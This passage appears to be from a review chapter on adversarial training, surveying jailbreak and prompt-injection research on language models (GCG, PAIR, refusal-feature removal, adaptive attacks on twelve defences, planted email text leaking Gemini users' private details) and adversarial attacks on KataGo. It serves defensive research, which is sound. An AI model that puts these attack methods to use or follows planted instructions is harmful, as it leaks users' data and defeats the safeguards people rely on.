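Howe and colleagues generated new attacks throughout training. In each round, they attacked the current model with 200 more messages and added the results to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 messages drawn from the pool and the clean data. After five rounds of training against GCG, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. The protection also held when GCG ran for longer than it had in training.

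Training against GCG protected models of every size from BEAST, the weaker attack. Resistance to BEAST grew in proportion to resistance to GCG, with no sign of levelling off. Training against random tokens gave much less protection from GCG. It cut GCG's success rate on the smallest models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained even less. As with image classifiers, the defender needed a search at least as strong as the attacker's, but not the same algorithm.

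### Moving the string

Howe and colleagues then kept GCG as the attack and changed only the position of the attack string. When they inserted it 90% of the way through the message, large models kept most of their protection, but small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, no model was reliably protected, though they ran this test only once per model because it took so much compute.

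An attacker can move a string from the end of an email to the beginning without any new technique. The models may have learned to discount odd text only when it is near the end of a message. Here the defender had trained many times against the attacker's exact algorithm, and the defence still failed because the threat model was too narrow. A defender who assumed that attackers can write anywhere in an email could have used the same algorithm and varied the string's position during training.

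For a model of a given size, when the defender doubled the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate on the spam task with less than twice the computing. The attacker needed an even smaller increase when the attack or its position differed from the one used in training. Larger models took more computing to attack relative to the computing used to train them, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain the advantage if this trend continues.

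### The attacker's strength

Two attackers can use the same method and still differ in skill. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much skill matters when one language model tries to persuade another to give a harmful answer. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, using PAIR and three similar methods. They first removed the safety training from the 22 open models used as attackers, because models with that training usually refuse to help with an attack.

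They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and the attack success rate $s$ approximately follows

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=k\delta+b.$$

The middle line across their targets had $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. Suppose the target scores 50%. An attacker with the same score has a gap of zero and should succeed on about 31% of harmful requests, given up to 25 attempts at each. An attacker scoring 60% should succeed on 48%, and one scoring 30% on 9%.

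Panfilov and colleagues' curve shows how a defender can misread a test, though it doesn't measure transfer because they did not train any defences. A company that tested this target with the weakest of the three attackers would find a success rate of 9%, but the strongest would succeed about five times as often with the same methods. Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human testers will find fewer and fewer jailbreaks as models become more capable, and this decline could likewise reflect the testers' limits as much as the model's safety.

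Four of the 29 targets, all early Llama models from Meta, resisted attacks far better than expected from their exam scores. The three Llama 2 models were known for refusing too much, and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that such training may have helped against the attacks they used, so a defender's choices can outweigh a large difference in capability.

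### Old tricks in new combinations

Many new jailbreaks reuse familiar tricks, such as presenting a request as academic research. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that most new jailbreaks recombine parts of old ones. If that is right, a defender with a good collection of past attacks already has most of the parts of future ones.

They tested the idea on 32 papers about attacks, published between November 2022 and November 2024:

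1. Language models compared original harmful requests with the altered versions in each paper and wrote down the skills that each alteration used. On the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues give a total of 16,901 skills.
2. An algorithm compressed these into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, or primitives, and a language model named and described each one.
3. To imitate a defender who cannot see the future, they built the dictionary from attacks that appeared before 15 August 2024.
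4. They then tried to express each skill from the later attacks as a weighted combination of a few primitives.

The later skills needed only five to seven primitives each on average. Adding more past attacks to the dictionary improved its explanations of later ones, until the gains levelled off.

This is good evidence that attackers reuse material, but describing an attack after it appears is easier than preparing for it. There are about five trillion ways to choose six primitives from 397, before counting different weights or wording, and a defender can train on only a tiny share of them. The later papers cover only about three months, so they provide little evidence about attacks on models with new abilities.

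Training on combinations is a more direct test. Dabas and colleagues' method, ASCoT, applies several primitives at once to a plain harmful request and trains the model to refuse the result. They report that this made two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns of conversation, without causing many unnecessary refusals. The trained open model also did better than OpenAI's o4-mini against most families of attack. Covering more primitives mattered more than adding training data, and models had to see several primitives combined to resist complex attacks. The defender in these experiments had no access to the later attackers but had two years of published attacks, which fits the weak form of the claim that defenders need attacks.

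### Learning from one example

A defender can sometimes learn a lot from the first attack. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested defences designed to block jailbreaks similar to a few that had already succeeded. They used six jailbreak strategies against three models, each protected by a filter on incoming requests.

In the best defence, a language model summarised the strategy in a successful jailbreak and wrote imitations that asked for other harmful things, making 1,000 attempts for each strategy. The defender then trained the filter on these imitations and on ordinary requests that it should let through. With one real example of each strategy, this cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold.

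Peng and colleagues also tested variants that the filter had not been trained on, and the reduction was more than 15-fold. For one strategy, the training examples hid requests in a simple letter cipher or in numerical codes for letters, and the variants used Morse code. For another, the variants used the same trick as the training examples but with a longer prompt. Peng and colleagues call these variants "out-of-distribution", but the filter had been trained on other examples of each strategy, so the result shows transfer only within a strategy.

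The filter let through about 12% of attacks across both tests without the imitations, and about 1.3% with the full set. Filters that matched patterns of characters did well on further attacks of the same kind but lost much more of their effectiveness on the variants than other types of filter did, as one would expect if they had learned the wording of the examples and not the strategy.

As in the online learning model, the defender learns only from attacks that succeed. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, and warn that the method may be inadequate if a single answer can do great damage. They add that attackers who know how the filter learns may be able to exploit it, and leave that for later research.

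### The refusal feature

Attacks that look different might still do the same thing inside the model. As a language model reads a request, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its internal state. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the space of these states, now known as the refusal feature. To find it, a researcher takes the average state over a set $H$ of harmful requests and subtracts the average over a set $B$ of harmless ones:

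$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the state at the end of request $x$. Suppose harmful requests average 5 along $r$ and harmless ones average 1. Setting a harmful request's value to 1, while leaving the rest of its state unchanged, makes the model treat the request as harmless and often comply.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, examined three models under four attacks: GCG, PAIR, the genetic algorithm AutoDAN, and a set of templates written by people. All four attacks moved the model's state in roughly the direction that removes the refusal feature. When Yu and colleagues reset the feature to its usual value for harmful requests, prompts that had worked mostly stopped working. The attacks therefore seem to depend on lowering the feature.

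Instead of running an attack, their training method, ReFAT, removes the refusal feature from the model's state on some of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates the feature every four training steps because the feature shifts as the model changes, much as an in-loop attacker renews its attacks. The training data contain plain harmful requests and harmless ones, but no jailbreaks.

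The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same requests and with R2D2, an older method that trains against GCG. It shows attack success rates, except in the last column, which gives the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
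| Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
| R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 80.0% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 97.2% |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 96.4% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 90.2% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 97.6% |

On Mistral, R2D2 also reduced the success of the three attacks it had not trained on, so training on GCG's gibberish prompts gave some protection against readable ones. But ReFAT did better against GCG without running it. R2D2 also needed about 1,700 times as many runs of the model as ReFAT. Two other methods search for damaging changes to the model's internal numbers. On Llama, they cut GCG's success rate to 11.8% and 9.1%, slightly better than ReFAT, but they did less well against PAIR, at 16.1% and 20.7%.

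ReFAT's limits seem to come from the requests used to calculate the refusal feature, which were in ordinary English. Some of the GCG strings that still worked made the model answer in Italian or in very casual English. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the feature from more varied requests.

### Evidence against a single mechanism

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, studied 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and reached a different conclusion. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal state at the end of a prompt whether the jailbreak will succeed. If all jailbreaks worked through the same simple feature, a probe trained on some methods should also predict the success of others.

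The probes were right at least about 70% to 80% of the time when the test included methods from training. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training at a time. On the missing method, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. The probes for a Mistral model did better than the rest, perhaps because that model had no explicit safety training.

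The two findings may be compatible. Yu and colleagues measured how successful prompts changed the model's state on average, while Kirch and colleagues looked for what separates successful prompts from those that fail. Different attacks could all lower the refusal feature in the end, but through different features of the prompt. Kirch and colleagues also accept that a universal feature may exist that their probes could not find.

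A defender who builds a detector from the internal signs of known jailbreaks may miss a new method altogether. Training the model to refuse even without its refusal feature doesn't require recognising the method, but it protects only against attacks that work by removing that feature.

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change a model's behaviour. When they pushed its internal state towards what a non-linear probe associated with failed jailbreaks, the average rate of compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%. So the probes had found features that affect behaviour, even though they transferred poorly as detectors.

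### Training without jailbreaks

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further in testing how little a defender needs to know about attacks. Their method leaves the language model's own parameters unchanged and rescales the output of some of its attention heads, the components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Training selects 20% of the heads and learns to multiply each one's output by a factor between 0.2 and 5, which depends on the text the head is processing. This is meant to strengthen heads that help the model refuse harmful requests and weaken those that hinder refusal.

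The smallest training set had 15 harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. In the main experiment, the harmful requests were divided equally among plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and jailbreaks generated by GCG. Obidov and colleagues then repeated the training with harmful requests of only one kind. They tested five models on 2,115 new harmful prompts, divided equally among plain requests and eight kinds of attack. The table shows the average share that the models rejected.

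| Harmful training requests | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | All nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Plain only | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| Human-written only | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| GCG only | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% | 97.2% |

Training on fifteen plain requests alone gave 96.44% over all nine kinds, nearly as high as the 96.58% from training on all three sources, which included jailbreaks. The models trained on plain requests still answered 98.5% of ordinary harmless requests, but they refused 10.3% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to shoot a goal in football.

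Training on examples of attacks still helped somewhat. Models trained only on human-written jailbreaks rejected more of every kind of attack in the table than models trained only on plain requests. They let through 1.5% of PAIR's prompts, compared with 6.2% for the models trained on plain requests. Training on GCG attacks helped most against GCG, but did slightly worse than training on plain requests against PAIR and human-written jailbreaks.

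The average over nine kinds of attack makes transfer look broader than it was. Six of the attacks, including GCG and an extension of it, use gradients to optimise strings. A defence that makes models more likely to refuse prompts containing gibberish would do well against all six. PAIR is the only attack tested that differs in kind from both GCG and the human-written jailbreaks.

A model can also achieve a high rejection rate by refusing nearly everything. Obidov and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's parameters, on the mixed set of 30 examples. The resulting models rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts, almost the same share as AttentionSwitch, but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary requests.

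### Old prompts and fresh searches

Plain requests were enough training data for AttentionSwitch but not for the refusal training in Yu and colleagues' experiments, which left GCG with a 28% success rate on Llama. The two studies used different models and changed different parts of them, which may explain much of the difference. Yu and colleagues also appear to have generated new GCG attacks against each trained model, whereas the main AttentionSwitch test seems to have reused prompts that GCG and PAIR had produced against the original models.

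Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models that had trained only on plain requests, to look for weaknesses that such old prompts would miss. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over the five models.

| Attack | Prompts made for the original model | New search against the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | 6.2% | 18.5% |

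The new searches succeeded two and a half to three times as often as the old prompts, but still much less often than the same attacks on the original models, where GCG succeeded 30% of the time and PAIR 51%. Most of the protection therefore remained against the new searches, though testing with the old prompts had overstated it.

Testing on old prompts can also hide differences between defences. After training on the mixed set, AttentionSwitch rejected 96.6% of the fixed prompts, and DDPO, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, rejected 96.0%. Against the new searches, after training on plain requests, the rejection rates were 85.2% and 79.5%. The training sets differed between the two tests, so the comparison isn't exact.

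A fixed test can show that a system is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because the best attacker may do better than the attacks tested. Howe and colleagues ran a new search against every trained model, but they still warn that a model that resists today's best attacks may not resist longer searches in future. None of their searches included an attacker who studies the defence and redesigns the method to beat it. Peng and colleagues note that attackers have publicly broken many language-model defences within hours of release.

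## Go programs trained repeatedly against their attacker

In experiments on the board game Go, the defender had the attacker's own algorithm and reran it against each hardened version of the program, as the strongest form of the claim requires. Go also favours the defender, because the best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the result of the game shows whether an attack worked. If access to the attacker's algorithm were enough to harden a system, it should have been enough here.

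### A loop of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it.

A cyclic group is a loop of connected stones around enemy stones. Suppose White has such a loop around a small black group, and Black is surrounding the loop from outside. Black needs six more moves to capture the loop, and White needs three to capture the stones inside it. White can play elsewhere for three moves, but must then attack the inner group. If White plays elsewhere a fourth time, Black captures the loop first, and the loop is often large enough to decide the game.

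KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when these studies began, often responds too late when the attacker threatens to capture its stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it lost this way. Its estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

Given a position, KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. Before each move, a search plays out possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. The amount of search is measured in visits, and more visits mean more positions examined. The network is trained on games that KataGo plays against itself.

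Loops are rare in those games. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator David Wu explains that the network applies patterns that hold for ordinary groups, and that some of these fail for loops. For example, an empty point enclosed by a group usually gives the group no lasting protection if the opponent holds two of the four points diagonal to it. In a loop, such a point sometimes does protect the group, because the stones next to it are also connected around the loop. Wu says that people can be fooled by this too, but usually understand it once someone explains it.

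### Training an attacker against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues built their attacker by changing KataGo's own training method:

1. Freeze a copy of KataGo, the victim, so that it no longer learns.
2. Give the attacking program, the adversary, a small network with random parameters.
3. Have the two play each other. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies.
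4. Train the adversary only on its own moves, since the aim is to beat the victim and not to imitate it.
5. Once the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or give the victim more search.

The attacker must be able to run the victim's network on any position, but doesn't need to see its parameters.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. The rule works however the game reaches that point, much as CaMeL blocks a planted instruction whatever its wording. No comparably simple rule covers loops, because a loop's safety depends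 on the empty points around several groups at once.

Wang and colleagues ran the same algorithm against the protected program, and this time it found the cyclic attack. The new adversary won 97% of games against the 2022 version of KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, far more than enough to beat any human. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

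The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its games and used it to beat a highly ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Running an attack helped to find flaws that people had not found in years of ordinary use.

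### Training on hand-made positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo played both sides from these positions and so learned how they turn out.

Training a Go program repeatedly against its attacker stopped the original adversary completely, but not new versions of it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that further training against the defended program raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%. This further training took 8% of the computing that had gone into the defended program, and the resulting attack was a slight variant of the original strategy.

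The developers and the researchers repeated this process. Against the December 2023 version of KataGo, Tseng and colleagues trained a cyclic adversary that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes one of its wins against a KataGo using 65,536 visits. By move 98, KataGo's stones formed a loose loop around the adversary's central stones. KataGo had its last chance to save the loop at move 210 and lost it at move 217.

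Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness they call the gift attack. KataGo offers the adversary two stones in a place where it would normally capture one back. But the adversary has arranged the game so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. A group that KataGo had effectively captured then survives. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

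The gift weakness existed before the hardening, since KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudge the same positions. Practice against loops did not fix it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, a KataGo developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same under different repetition rules. The same shape often occurs harmlessly in ordinary games, so the network may have learned to ignore the one case in which it matters. The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects mistakes about loops.

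In February 2024 the developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another adversary, which used a larger loop and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The Go expert had needed over 20 attempts to copy the previous cyclic attack by hand, but won on the third attempt with the new one.

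### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions are a fixed set of attacks, even if developers occasionally add to them, so Tseng and colleagues also tried an in-loop attacker. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim on 82% games against itself and 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim.

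Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it faced in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The final victim beat all the earlier adversaries, but a ninth adversary trained against it won 42% of their games even at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also attacked the final victim with two adversaries that were not used in the nine rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It found a new cyclic attack, in which it leaves many of its own stones in "atari" (open to immediate capture). KataGo could save its loop by capturing some of them, but instead it connects two of its own stones and loses the loop. The other adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and "stalls" by passing on its first few moves.

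The table gives the attackers' win rates at different amounts of search by the victim.

| Program attacked | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo December 2023, hand-made positions | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, more hand-made positions | Larger loop | – | 75% | 56% |
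| Victim after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| Victim after nine rounds | New, "atari" | 81% | 4% | – |
| Victim after nine rounds | New, "stall" | 91% | 5% | – |

Hardening did make attacks harder. The original adversary quickly went from beating an undefended KataGo that used little search to beating it when it used a lot. Both new adversaries almost always lost to the nine-round victim at 4,096 visits, and their training had stopped making progress. Tseng and colleagues warn against reading much into this stall, because the original adversary had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth adversary also shows that weaknesses remained at high search.

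The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days of computing, less than 5% of the 28,296 that went into its victim. Most of the victim's total went into ordinary Go training before the hardening started. The hardening itself, including all the adversaries it used, took about 6,600 GPU-days. The attacker needed about a fifth of that, which is still an advantage but a much smaller one than the comparison with the victim's total suggests.

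Most of the compute used for hardening went into finding attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A defender can therefore learn to beat a known adversary with relatively little compute, but also has to train the next adversary. The hardened program became slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it still played far above human level.

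### Changing the network

The original cyclic adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs, without training against either. All three programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might process each part of a loop locally and fail to detect that the ends join.

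To test whether convolution causes the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which every part of the board can influence every other part within a single layer. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human professionals with 32,768 visits. A cyclic adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% at 512 visits. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of fading as the program improved. Convolution is therefore not the cause, though a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

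A network that mixes the two designs has done better on a narrower test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers and tested the network on 24 games that Wang and colleagues published. The cyclic attack succeeded 23.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. Both networks learned from human games, so the mixed design helped without any training on attacks. But the 24 games are a fixed attack, and both kinds of adversarial training that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against fixed attacks before new adversaries beat them.

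KataGo moved to a transformer-based design in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These reported gains are in ordinary play, and being strong in ordinary play did not protect earlier versions from cyclic attacks.

### How alike the attackers were

The new attackers resembled the old ones in nearly every respect that might help a defence to transfer. They could make the same moves and were trained with the same algorithm. All but the gift adversary exploited the same weakness, and most were no stronger than the adversaries the defender had trained against. The main differences came from their starting point, their practice opponents and chance. Even so, adversarial training often failed against them. As Montasser and colleagues noted, nobody had proved that adversarial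 training would work.

The cyclic attacks are nearly the same to a person. The loops differ in size and position, and the stones inside them form different shapes, but the defence is always to capture the inner stones in time. Tseng and colleagues judge that anyone who knows how to beat one of the nine adversaries would almost certainly know how to beat them all. But a different inner shape could be enough to make KataGo's network repeat the mistake.

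Some protection carried over to an attack that was not used in the nine rounds. Over the first four rounds, the victims became steadily better at beating the cyclic adversary trained against the December 2023 KataGo, and that adversary won only 5% of games against the final victim. But the ninth adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never practised against and which had trained on hand-made cyclic positions for a year. Training against some cyclic attacks therefore worked against one unfamiliar variant and failed against another, and the defender could not have predicted which from anything obvious to a human player.

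### Whether more training would work

Tseng and colleagues give two explanations for these failures. The first is that the networks generalise inefficiently, needing many examples to learn what a beginner learns from a few. The second is that the training has too little variety. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same weaknesses, so training gives neither side much incentive to try a loop.

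Each new adversary adds less variety to the training than one might expect. The KataGo developer who commented on *Beyond the Board* lists several ways cyclic positions differ, such as the size of the loop, whether the stones inside it can survive, and how many empty points each group has. Ten such features with two possibilities each would give 1,024 kinds of position. An adversary usually finds one or two that work and then has no incentive to look for more. Over the nine rounds, each adversary took an average of 568 GPU-days and taught the victim roughly one new strategy. Howe and colleagues could generate many more new attacks in each round when they hardened language models.

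Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of computing, since attacking the hardened version had already taken more computing per point of win rate. Tseng and colleagues also think a large enough collection of attacks might work, and suggest looking for algorithms that produce varied adversaries with less computing. Wu is more doubtful. In the interview Go Magic published, he said that hand-made examples had corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but that there are too many rare combinations to cover and that the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

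Another option is to train against a varied population of opponents from the beginning. Some of these methods aim for a minimax strategy, like the guard's in the two-door example. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two population methods, League and PSRO, in a two-player fighting game. Both generally produced fighters that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. However, an adversary trained against each frozen fighter eventually won more than half its games, and human players beat the fighters fairly consistently with the simple tactic of defending and using well-timed low kicks.

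Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the victim program while the adversary is still learning. In their experiments, the adversary could train indefinitely against a program that never changed. This is realistic for software that anyone can download, such as KataGo. But a company that runs a program on its own servers could notice an opponent building the same loop in game after game, and retrain the program or block the opponent before the attack works reliably.

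## Language-model defences tested by attackers who adapt

Designers of language-model defences usually test them with old attack prompts or with a standard attack program not adapted to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences with attacks they had adapted to each one. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

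### Four attackers and twelve defences

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attacks they thought most likely to work from their four families:

- The gradient attack was GCG. They ran it against only one defence, because gradient methods are still unreliable on text.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model wrote a prompt, saw the defended system's reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. Training on many such sessions shifted the attacking model towards whatever had scored well.
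- The search attack kept a pool of promising prompts. One language model rewrote them, another scored the results from 1 to 10, and the best went back into the pool, for up to 800 attempts.
- More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the success rate of the best automated attack on each defence.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
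| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | about 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters text with a classifier | 90% |
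| PromptGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters text with a classifier | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks text with a hidden test | over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time in secret | 95% |

The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table doesn't rank them. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy at the attacker's task, which was about as high as with no defence. The human competitors beat every challenge in the competition.

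Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the defences that rely on the weak form of the claim. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of those the search attack produced. Experience of known attacks was therefore not enough, at least with the range of attacks these designers used.

### What each side knew

Attacks on MELON show roughly how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise whatever the tools returned. If the agent takes the same actions both times, they probably came from planted text, and MELON raises an alarm. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, a search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search information about how MELON works, it found instructions that took effect only in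 the normal run, and success rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret would have stopped about a fifth of the attacks that an informed attacker could carry out, which is a good reason to follow Kerckhoffs and assume that the attacker knows the design.

Data Sentinel was designed to resist attackers who adapt. It uses a language model that has to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the word is missing from the output, the model has probably followed the text instead. Its designers tuned the detector with a minimax objective, similar to the min–max formula for adversarial training, and reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement learning attack evaded it every time. The attack's prompts kept the answer format but changed what the task meant, which the designers' own attacks presumably had not done.

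A defender's automated attacker can also miss weaknesses that people find. Nasr and colleagues compared the search attack with the human competitors on 29 combinations of model, defence and task. The search succeeded on 69% and the competitors together on 100%, so a defender who relied on the search would have approved about nine systems that people could break. The comparison favours the humans, because many of them tried each task independently while the search ran once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

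Nasr and colleagues conclude from these results and earlier work on image classifiers that only adversarial training with an attacker in the training loop gives meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack searched over during training. The evidence for these restrictions comes from image classifiers. For language models, the best tests come from the attackers that developers have since built for their own systems.

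### Gemini and a tool left out of training

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked and retrained its own model. Each test conversation contained a private detail, such as a passport number. The attacker planted text in an email or calendar entry that Gemini would read, and succeeded if Gemini then passed the detail on. Three automated attacks each searched for one text that would work in many conversations. TAP and Actor-Critic write ordinary language and revise it, while Beam Search adds random tokens. Finding a text that was highly successful against an undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

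Google used the output of all three attacks to generate thousands more, paired them with safe responses, and included the pairs in Gemini 2.5's training. This is more like training on a large stock of attacks, renewed between versions, than running an attacker inside the training loop. The training data covered the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows success rates for new attacks on each version.

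| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Resistance to random tokens carried over completely to the calendar, but resistance to TAP hardly carried over, although Google had TAP's exact algorithm and had trained on its output. Howe and colleagues' models failed in a similar way when a familiar attack string appeared in a new position. Gemini 2.5's greater capability may be part of the problem. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

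Google had 1,799 attack prompts that were made for Gemini 2.0 and used five tools absent from the training data. These prompts succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say that without new attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

Adapting an attack doesn't always make it stronger, though. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0 against each of the three attacks. In eight of the 24 combinations, prompts made for the undefended model worked better than prompts made for the defended one. The researchers suspect that in these cases the defence gave the search misleading feedback without removing the weakness, much as gradient masking does in image classifiers. A careful tester therefore needs to try prompts made for the undefended model as well as search for new ones against the defended model.

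The most effective defence against TAP in the calendar test was a warning of a sentence or two, placed after the retrieved material, telling the model not to reveal private information. It cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The person writing such a warning has to know what attackers want but not how they will ask for it. One drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private details with people they trust.

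### Training both sides together

The attacker learns along with the defender in self-play training. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles. It rewrites a request to get past the defender, then answers the rewritten request as the defender, and a separate model judges the answer.

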